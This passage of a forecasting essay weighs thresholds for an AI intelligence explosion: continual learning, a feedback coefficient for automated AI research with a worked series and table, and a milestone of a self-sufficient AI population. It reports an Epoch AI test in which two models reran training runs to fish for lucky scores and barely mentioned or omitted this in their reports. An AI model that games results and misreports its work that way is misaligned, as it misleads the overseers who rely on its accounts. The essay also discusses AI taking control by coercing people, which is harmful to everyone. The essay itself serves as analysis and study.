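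Another commenter suggested that practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn. Someone could test this by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster.

Models have improved enormously since then, but the problem remains unsolved. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, still listed continual learning and memory among the things AI lacked, and in October he shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In November Patel was still arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

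AI companies have earned more without continual learning than he expected, though. In December 2025 he predicted that they would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion a year by August 2026, so AI can produce a lot of value without it. AI revenue could still rise a lot later, because it is about 1% or less of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year.

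Patel has also changed his mind about which abilities AI will gain first. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. By November 2026 he expected self-improving AI to reach superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). If that forecast is right, AI could be able to do AI research before it can learn an ordinary job, and that research could produce the ability to learn one.

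### Automated AI research

AI that improves AI is the candidate closest to Turing's critical mass, and the same sum applies to it. If each unit of improvement makes AI better at research, so that it produces *k* further units, the total is

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *kS* = *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this series from the original leaves *S* − *kS* = 1, so *S* = 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1.

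In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a nuclear reaction to argue that smooth progress can have sudden results. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky sketches how this might happen with AI. A laboratory uses a system in a dozen internal experiments, where it helps build smaller AIs. The laboratory then has the next version work on its own design. The resulting system is better at building AIs, the excited developers give it ten times as much computing power, and it produces something far more general. Yudkowsky stresses that this is only one possible path.

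Yudkowsky was responding to *Takeoff speeds*, in which Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Christiano expected AI that speeds up research slightly to come before AI that speeds it up a lot, so people would see the feedback loop strengthening.

How much warning they get depends on how long each round of improvement takes. The table assumes each round takes three months and counts the original unit of improvement.

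| *k* | Total after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 19 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 21 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 14 | 64 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 13 | 75 | 10,000 | No limit |

There is no sudden change when *k* reaches 1. For the first five years, a *k* of 0.99 gives almost the same result as a *k* of 1. Crossing the threshold looks sudden in a bomb because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. A round of AI research takes much longer because it involves designing, training and testing a model.

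Christiano is therefore right if *k* rises slowly. An industry with a *k* of 0.9 would eventually get ten times as much improvement from each of its own discoveries, and everyone working there would notice. Yudkowsky's comparison fits better if *k* goes from 0.5 to 1.5 within a few rounds, perhaps because one insight makes AI much better at research. People outside the laboratory might then see very little before the explosion.

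### Returns to AI research

The value of *k* depends largely on how quickly good ideas run out. Let *r* be the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the researchers then doubles efficiency *r* more times, so *k* equals *r*.

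If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes only 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that their model suggests ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule one out unless *r* is below 1.

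The threshold could come before full automation, or even full automation might not reach it. As long as people do some of the research, doubling the number of AI researchers might count as only half a doubling of total effort, which would make *k* half of *r*. If *r* is 2, *k* would then reach 1 while people are still needed. If *r* is 0.8, *k* stays below 1 even when AI does all the research. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower *k* further.

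METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This allows a very rough estimate of *k* in October 2026. Without AI's contribution, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If all of this came from a steady feedback loop, 1/(1 − *k*) would be about 1.7 and *k* about 0.4. The true value could be higher, because recent improvements may not have had their full effect yet. It could also be lower, since METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, as Noahpinion points out.

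A *k* of 0.4 is what Christiano called mediocre self-improvement, so he seems to have been right about the order of events. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, still predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics. Speaking to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

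Other forecasters are less sure. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. They meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

### Epoch AI's research test

A test by Epoch AI in October 2026 shows how far AI was from doing research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy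 Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and accounting for this reduces the figure to 15%. The method seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye count as a failure to improve.

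Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check every one, which would use up much of the time it had saved.

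Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still didn't match its result. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried this too, but gave up after several failed experiments. So models are limited by their ability to carry out good ideas as well as their ability to come up with them.

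The test covers a single problem, and a published method is a demanding standard because researchers rarely publish their failures. It also measures AI working alone, whereas *k* can rise when AI helps people. But other evidence supports its result. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon also lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch (2026) estimates a roughly 30% chance that the company will report crossing at least one of them by late 2027.

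Patel expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks that in both fields persistence brings results and many easy discoveries remain. But answers are harder to check in AI research. A computer can confirm a proof, while testing a training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results, and Sol and Fable 5 exploited that noise.

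Spotting the threshold early requires a more gradual measure than success or failure on a whole project. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a first attempt, which rates over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. If the ratings rise steadily, *k* is probably rising too.

### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a more physical milestone on Planned Obsolescence, which she called a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with all the chips, robots, factories and power plants they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted a milestone that people couldn't claim had already been reached, as they do with AGI.

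Such a population would first have to maintain what it has, using robots to repair power lines and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, it would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips with lithography machines and build new power plants. Over centuries it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from its industry, and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. All this would require new science and technology.

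Hendrycks and colleagues define a weaker idea, self-sustaining AI, as AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. A program that earned money online and rented its own servers might qualify, but it would stop if the people running the power stations died.

The threshold resembles von Neumann's critical size, below which machines can't reproduce without losing complexity. Suppose 10% of an AI population's chips fail each year. If its factories add 9% a year, the population slowly shrinks, and if they add 11%, it slowly grows. But if the factories depend on one part that only people can make, production stops once the spares run out. Half of the chips would still be working six and a half years later, so the AIs might have time to learn to make the part.

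Usefulness would hardly change at this threshold, because AIs would only be taking over the last few parts that people had been supplying. If an economy needs tasks done in fixed proportions, and people still do 1% of them and can move between them, output can already grow a hundredfold before human labor limits it. Large benefits would therefore come well before full self-sufficiency.

The danger changes more, because until AIs can look after themselves, killing everyone would also destroy them. Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. She adds that AIs might take control earlier, by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work, so developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

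Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, and that it might happen within five. Lee disputes the ten-year forecast, which depends on robots and factories as well as on AI's abilities. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can, and regulation and habit to add no more than a couple of years.

In late 2026 people still built and maintained nearly everything that AI runs on. Erdil forecasts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed, which is far less than running a chip factory requires. Cotra expects a period near the threshold when robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are essential.

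| Proposed threshold | What to measure | Position in late 2026 | Why a jump might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by definition | Performance across the full range of human mental abilities | Superhuman at some tasks and poor at others; latest published score 57%, for GPT-5 | The last missing ability may be holding back the others |
| Continual learning | How much an AI improves over months in a job, and how much it retains | Models improve within a session but retain little afterward | AI could fill whole jobs, and copies could pool their experience |
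| Automated AI research | *k*, the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces | *k* very roughly 0.4 at Anthropic; 15% and 2% of a human method's gain in Epoch AI's test | Improvement feeds on itself once *k* reaches 1, suddenly if *k* rises fast |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Whether AI could maintain and copy itself if every human died | People still run the mines, factories and power plants | AI would no longer depend on people, which raises the danger more than the usefulness |
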